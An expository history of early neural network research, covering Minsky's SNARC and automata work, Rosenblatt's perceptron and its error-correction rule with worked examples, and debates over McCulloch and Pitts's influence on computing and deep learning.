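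When the machine did something the experimenters liked, they pressed a reward button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected each knob to the chain only if the unit's capacitor still held a charge from recent firing. The more recently a unit had fired, the further its knob turned, which made the unit more likely to pass the next signal. The reward reached every unit that had fired recently, including any that had not contributed to the success, so it took many trials for the useful units to become more likely to pass signals than the others.

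Minsky and Edmonds wired the units together at random on a plugboard and used the machine to simulate a rat in a maze. Minsky said that they copied the maze from one built by Claude Shannon, whose own maze-learning machine used relays instead of a nervous system. According to a 2019 account of SNARC in The Scientist, the "rat" was a signal travelling through the network, and the two men probably followed it on an arrangement of lights, though the details are unclear. The rats made fewer wrong turns as rewards accumulated, and several could run at once. But Minsky remembered that the machine learned slowly and could not learn some things. He decided almost as soon as it was finished that "this theory wasn't good enough".

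### What SNARC owed to whom

For SNARC, Minsky took from McCulloch and Pitts the general idea of a machine made of many simple neuron-like units whose signals either pass or do not. The machine differed from their model in nearly everything else. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron always fires when its inputs meet the threshold, whereas a unit in SNARC fired with a probability that training could change. McCulloch and Pitts also worked out their wiring from a logical formula, while Minsky wired SNARC at random and relied on rewards to make it useful.

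Minsky took the idea of reward from psychology. B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist at Harvard, studied how animals repeat actions that bring rewards, and Minsky described his plan as a "Skinner based reinforcement learning theory" with a random network of neurons added.

History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* calls SNARC a network of "Hebb synapses". The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a connection from one neuron to another grows stronger when the first fires shortly before the second. (Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* gives much the same summary.) McCulloch and Pitts's changeable synapse had worked similarly.

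SNARC was Hebbian only loosely, because its learning rule was closer to Skinner's ideas than to Hebb's. Like Hebb's rule, SNARC changed a connection according to what had just happened there. But Hebb's rule involves no reward, so a rat that kept taking the same wrong turn would strengthen the connections that led to it. In SNARC, a wrong turn changed nothing unless a reward soon followed.

### The thesis, the 1956 paper and the textbook

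Minsky's doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems and Its Application to the Brain-Model Problem* (1954), was about a more capable machine. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, he said this machine would predict what might happen and compare the predictions instead of responding at random. In *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, Minsky (2011) recalled that the thesis ran to 300 or 400 pages and first explained how neurons could do logical reasoning, then, in shorter chapters, how networks could learn to predict streams of data. McCulloch and Pitts had worked on reasoning with neurons, and Minsky added prediction and reinforcement. He admitted that he no longer remembered exactly what the thesis contained. He never published it, and he thought nobody had followed up its ideas.

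His work on automata stayed much closer to the 1943 model. "Some Universal Elements for Finite Automata" appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, the same volume as the published version of Kleene's memorandum. MIT's list of Minsky's publications describes it as theorems about very small sets of logic elements that are universal, meaning that copies of them are enough to build any finite automaton. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron that computes A AND NOT B shows how small such a set can be. If A always carries a pulse, the neuron computes NOT B. For a variable A, feeding NOT B into the inhibitory input of a second such neuron gives A AND B, provided another unit delays A by one step. NOT and AND are enough to build any other logical function. In the published version of his paper, Kleene had suggested a problem of this kind, which was to find the properties that parts need if nets of them are to represent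 every regular event.

Minsky also used the McCulloch–Pitts neuron of 1943 in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). *Minsky's neural automata*, a later summary of one chapter, describes how he built gates, switches, pulse counters and simple arithmetic circuits from these neurons, then proved that every finite-state machine can be simulated by some net. His construction is more direct than Kleene's because it has a unit for each combination of a state and an input.

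A machine that tracks whether it has received an odd number of pulses, without storing the count, has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". At each moment it receives either a pulse or no pulse, on separate lines. As a net, it needs four units, one for each combination of state and input, each with a threshold of 2. The unit for "odd so far, and now a pulse" takes input from the pulse line and from the two units whose firing leaves the count odd, "even so far, and now a pulse" and "odd so far, and now no pulse". It fires when the pulse line and one of those two units were both active one step earlier. The other three units work in the same way, and a single starting signal stands in for "even so far" at the first moment. Only one unit fires at a time, and none needs an inhibitory input.

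None of these nets learns. By then Minsky had lost interest in building intelligence out of neurons. In *The end of my PhD on learning machines*, he dated the change to about 1956 or 1957, more than ten years before his 1969 book on perceptrons with Seymour Papert. He decided to start with the mind's highest functions and work out what smaller machines those functions would need to support them.

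### A year with McCulloch

Minsky also knew McCulloch personally. In the recording *Warren McCulloch*, he said that he "must have spent most of a year just hanging around him" and sometimes travelled with him. He dated this to around the beginning of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. McCulloch died in 1969, a year before the laboratory was formally founded, so Minsky probably meant the research group that preceded it. That would still be several years after SNARC and the thesis. Minsky's dates may be unreliable, since in the same recording he said Pitts was fourteen when he worked with McCulloch, but Pitts was born in 1923 and did not meet McCulloch until 1941.

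Minsky said he learned an attitude to work from McCulloch. McCulloch once took him along when he went to explain something to "the psychologists". Only six or seven people were there, but McCulloch spoke as if to the whole world. Minsky concluded that one should not waste people's time on unimportant things, though he added that nobody could live up to this. He also tried to understand how McCulloch saw so much importance in ordinary things, and compared him to the physicist Richard Feynman, who could look at a small wave on the water and see how the universe works. He thought people might one day rank McCulloch with Bertrand Russell among the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century.

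Minsky did not mention learning any technique from McCulloch during that year. He had taken the model neuron from the 1943 paper years earlier, as a student, and by the time he travelled with McCulloch he was working on symbolic reasoning instead.

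## The perceptron, and how histories trace deep learning to McCulloch

Frank Rosenblatt (1928–1971), an American psychologist, began working on learning nets in 1957, around the time Minsky was giving them up. He worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the Office of Naval Research. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" that learns to tell stimuli apart. He took the view he called "connectionist", that a brain stores what it has learned as new connections, so a familiar stimulus sets off the right response without a separate step of looking it up. Some other theorists thought the brain keeps coded images and compares each new stimulus with them.

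### From the logical neuron to the association unit

The simplest perceptron has three layers. The first is a retina of sensory points, each on or off. The second contains association units, each with excitatory and inhibitory connections from points scattered at random over the retina. The third contains response units, each of which receives signals from many association units. In the 1958 design, each response unit also inhibits the association units that do not send it signals, so one response dominates.

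An association unit is much like a McCulloch–Pitts neuron. It either fires or does not, it has a fixed threshold, and training does not alter the connections leading into it. But its inhibitory inputs subtract from the total instead of preventing the unit from firing. Suppose a unit has three excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2. If all four are active, the total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the unit fires, whereas a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with the same inputs would not.

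Because the wiring is random, no logical formula can describe what a given unit will do until someone traces its connections, so Rosenblatt calculated probabilities. Suppose a stimulus lights up half of a large retina, so that each of the unit's four connections has an even chance of being active. There are 16 equally likely patterns of activity, and the unit fires in five of them: three with two excitatory connections active and no inhibition, one with all three excitatory connections active and no inhibition, and one with all four connections active. About 31 per cent of such units should respond. Rosenblatt also calculated the chance that a unit responding to one stimulus will respond to another, which depends on how much the two overlap on the retina. He found that these two probabilities mattered most for predicting how fast a perceptron learns.

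The perceptron learns by changing the "value" of each association unit, which sets how strongly the unit's impulses affect the response units. In the simplest of Rosenblatt's three schemes, a unit gains value whenever it is active and keeps the gain. In another, active units gain value and inactive ones lose it, so the total stays the same. For example, if 20 of the 100 units feeding a response are active and gain 1 each, the other 80 lose 0.25 each. The first response to a stimulus depends on chance, but the gains make the same response more likely next time.

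| | McCulloch–Pitts neuron | Association unit (1958) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | All or none | All or none |
| Active inhibitory input | Blocks firing | Subtracts from the total |
| Wiring | Chosen to fit a logical formula | Largely random |
| Effect of training | None | Changes the strength of the output |
| Mathematics | Logic | Probability |

### Learning from errors

The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron learning rule is different from these schemes, because it changes the weights only when the machine gives a wrong answer. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, covered error correction at length. The usual modern form is

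w ← w + η(y − ŷ)x.

Here x is the list of inputs to a response unit and w is the list of their weights. The correct output y and the unit's actual output ŷ are each 1 or 0, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the correction. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The weight on an extra input that is always 1 takes the place of the threshold, so training can adjust it like any other weight.

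Suppose η = 0.1 and the unit should answer 1 to the following input:

| Input | Value of x | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| First association unit | 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second association unit | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third association unit | 1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The old weights give −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. After the correction, the sum is −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the unit outputs 1. The second association unit was inactive and did not contribute to the error, so its weight stays the same. If the unit had output 1 when it should have output 0, the rule would have subtracted 0.1 from the weights of the active inputs.

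Correcting the weights for one example can make the answer to another wrong, but the corrections eventually stop if some set of weights gives the right answer to every example. The proof usually given today takes η = 1 and starts the weights w at zero. Let u be a list of weights of length 1 that puts every example on the correct side of zero by at least some margin m, and let no input list be longer than L. Each correction raises w·u by at least m, so after k corrections w·u is at least km. The rule adds an input only when the weighted sum was too low and subtracts one only when it was too high, so each correction adds at most L² to the squared length of w. After k corrections, w is therefore no longer than L√k. Since u has length 1, w·u cannot exceed the length of w, so km ≤ L√k. The number of corrections k is therefore at most (L/m)², however many times the rule goes through the examples.

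This guarantee covers only the last layer of weights. Rosenblatt also tried to train the connections from the retina to the association units, using what he called "back-propagating" error correction. Today's backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error. This does not work with all-or-none units, because a slight change in a weight usually does not change the unit's output. In the 1980s researchers replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve, which let them train several layers together.

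### What Rosenblatt said about his sources

Rosenblatt wrote that his model neuron was "a direct descendant of that originally proposed by McCulloch and Pitts". In the same sentence he said his philosophical approach owed most to the theories of Hebb and Friedrich Hayek and to the experiments of Karl Lashley. Lashley, an American psychologist, had found that rats could lose various parts of the cortex and still keep much of what they had learned. Rosenblatt had first designed the perceptron to account for memories spread across the cortex in this way.

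The economist Hayek had argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that the brain sorts stimuli through the connections it has built up. Rosenblatt drew on Hebb, Hayek and others in assuming that the important networks are largely random at birth, that activity makes lasting changes in them, and that similar stimuli come to excite the same cells. Similarity therefore depends on the network and its history as well as on the shape of the stimulus. Rosenblatt found these writers' work the most suggestive available but far from rigorous, and thought it hard to tell whether the systems they described would work.

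Rosenblatt thought McCulloch and Pitts had applied their rigour to the wrong problem. In 1958 he grouped their brain models with those of Rashevsky, Kleene, Minsky and others, which he said "amount simply to logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". These models required precise wiring and exact timing, and often more neurons than a brain could spare. Their defenders expected later refinements to remove these faults, but Rosenblatt disagreed, writing that "a difference in principle is clearly indicated". He chose probability theory over symbolic logic because he wanted to analyse systems for which he knew only the general plan, not the exact wiring.

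He set out the disagreement more fully in the 1962 book, where he distinguished two ways of building brain models. A "monotypic" theorist decides what the brain should compute and designs a net to compute it. One of his examples was a 1947 design by Pitts and McCulloch, which brings a visual image to a standard size and position before comparing it with stored quantities. A "genotypic" theorist starts with rules for generating a class of networks, such as how many connections each unit has and how they are distributed, and then finds out what those networks tend to do.

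Rosenblatt considered the monotypic approach logically sound but scientifically disappointing. Designing the net required a nearly complete description of an organism's behaviour, which nobody had for any species. The finished wiring diagram could not predict anything beyond that description, and nobody could trace real connections finely enough to test it. Since countless different nets compute the same function, building one only confirmed again that such nets exist. Von Neumann had made a similar complaint in 1946.

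Rosenblatt also objected that a moment with no neural activity would erase any memory held in a loop, a weakness that McCulloch and Pitts had acknowledged. He still credited them with "important analytic tools", including their model neuron and the theorems about which nets exist.

Rosenblatt probably drew the line between the two camps too sharply. Piccinini mentions that "A Statistical Consequence of the Logical Calculus of Nervous Nets", a short 1943 follow-up by McCulloch, Pitts and Rashevsky's colleague Herbert Landahl, was meant to connect McCulloch and Pitts's theory with the continuous quantities in Rashevsky's theory. Minsky was also hard to place. Rosenblatt put him among the logicians in 1958 and among the theorists with "a probabilistic approach" in 1962. There were grounds for both, since Minsky had proved theorems about logic elements and had also built SNARC.

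### McCulloch, Rosenblatt and Minsky at Teddington

All three men gave papers at the Symposium on the Mechanization of Thought Processes, at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates the symposium to 24–27 November 1958 and lists Minsky's paper, on artificial intelligence and heuristic programming (writing programs that use rules of thumb). Rosenblatt presented two theorems about the perceptron.

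McCulloch's paper, "Agatha Tyche: Of Nervous Nets – the Lucky Reckoners", was about how to get reliable results from neurons whose thresholds shift at random. The first two words of the title are Greek for "good luck", and the paper later appeared in his collected essays. By 1958, then, McCulloch was allowing for chance in his nets, but he treated it as a disturbance that a well-designed net should withstand while it computed a logical function chosen in advance. Rosenblatt started with random wiring and let training determine the function.

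Rosenblatt and Minsky were still on good-humoured terms a few years later. In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt recommended Minsky's article "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" as "an entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition". He was harsher about the newspapers, which had reported the perceptron under headlines about a Frankenstein monster and a Navy robot that thinks. He complained that people took "perceptron" for the name of one machine, when he had meant a class of nerve nets, and insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model".

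### The 1969 book

Even with adjustable weights, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or, for much the same reason that a single McCulloch–Pitts neuron cannot. Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African-born mathematician at MIT, proved much more general limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). They showed that to determine whether the number of active points on its retina is odd, a perceptron with one trained layer needs at least one association unit that receives input from every point. They also showed that if each association unit receives input from no more than some fixed number of points, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure on a large retina is in one piece. These theorems do not cover networks with several trained layers. Papert had earlier written the introduction to McCulloch's collected essays, *Embodiments of Mind* (1965).

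### Three claims about the 1943 paper

Writers often cite McCulloch and Pitts's paper as the starting point of neural network research. Piccinini rejects this because Rashevsky's group was already studying networks of neurons mathematically. Rosenblatt's history of the field, written only two decades after the events, supports him. It traces the design of nerve nets to two sources, Turing's 1936 paper with the computers that followed it, and the work of Rashevsky's group from the late 1930s. Rosenblatt wrote that McCulloch and Pitts were the first to state the doctrine and many of its main theorems explicitly, in 1943. He therefore gave them substantial credit, but for work on logical nets, which he was trying to replace.

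Another common claim is that McCulloch and Pitts proved their nets equal in power to Turing machines. Piccinini quotes one version, which says they "proved" that enough of their units, suitably connected, "are capable of universal computation". He objects that McCulloch and Pitts proved no results about what their nets can compute, and that they recognised that a net without a tape can do less than a Turing machine.

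Von Neumann overstated the theorems in 1948, which may have helped spread this error. Rosenblatt quoted a similar summary by von Neumann in 1962, and himself wrote that such networks could represent "any logical proposition whatever". McCulloch and Pitts were more careful in the abstract of their 1943 paper, where they promised a net only for a logical expression "satisfying certain conditions".

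The version that Piccinini quotes also gives the nets "appropriate synaptic weights", which makes the 1943 neuron sound like an untrained perceptron. The original model had no weights. A neuron fired if enough of its excitatory synapses were active and none of its inhibitory synapses were. The mistake is understandable because one can rewrite any McCulloch–Pitts neuron as a weighted unit that behaves the same way. If the neuron has n excitatory inputs, each of them gets a weight of 1 and each inhibitory input gets a weight of −n. One active inhibitory input then brings the total to zero or below, and the unit cannot fire.

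Describing the McCulloch-Pitts neuron in terms of weights is harmless for teaching the model, but it is misleading as history because it makes adjusting the weights look like the obvious next step. McCulloch and Pitts replaced changeable synapses with fixed wiring. Rosenblatt needed connections that could change because he did not know in advance what function his network should compute.

### Whether computers and neural networks have a common origin

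In a passage Piccinini uses as his epigraph, Lettvin said that McCulloch and Pitts's theory inspired the future enthusiasts of artificial intelligence, not neurobiologists. Piccinini's list of their contributions includes a forerunner of finite automata, a technique that inspired logic design, the first use of computation to address the mind–body problem, and the first computational theory of mind and brain in the modern sense, but it does not include learning networks.

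Olshausen and Hillar make a stronger claim in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*. They contrast digital computers, in which a central clock coordinates a cascade of logical operations, with neural networks, which multiply lists of numbers by tables of weights and apply thresholds in loosely coordinated parallel streams. They find it surprising that both architectures "share a common origin in this landmark paper".

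In Communications of the ACM, the historians of computing Haigh and Priestley describe the early interest in nerve nets as "quite different" from the later interest in neural networks for artificial intelligence, whereas Olshausen and Hillar see a common root. The cyberneticians of the 1940s treated circuits, brains and logical propositions as different ways of expressing the same relationships between inputs and outputs, and they liked nerve nets because the nets carried out logic. Later researchers took up neural networks to avoid symbols and propositional logic.

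Rosenblatt's writings support both accounts, but on different points. He took his neuron from McCulloch and Pitts and said so, and von Neumann had acknowledged them just as openly in the EDVAC report. The two technologies therefore share an ancestor at the level of the single unit. The claim about architectures goes too far, since von Neumann did not get the plan of the EDVAC from the 1943 paper. Olshausen and Hillar name two operations as typical of neural networks, multiplication by weights and thresholding. The 1943 model includes the threshold but not the weights, which are the part of the network that changes during learning.

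Haigh and Priestley's contrast also describes Rosenblatt's motives well. He rejected logic as the language for brain models within a year or so of starting work, in the article that introduced the perceptron to psychologists. The contrast fits Minsky less well, who moved from learning nets to symbolic reasoning.
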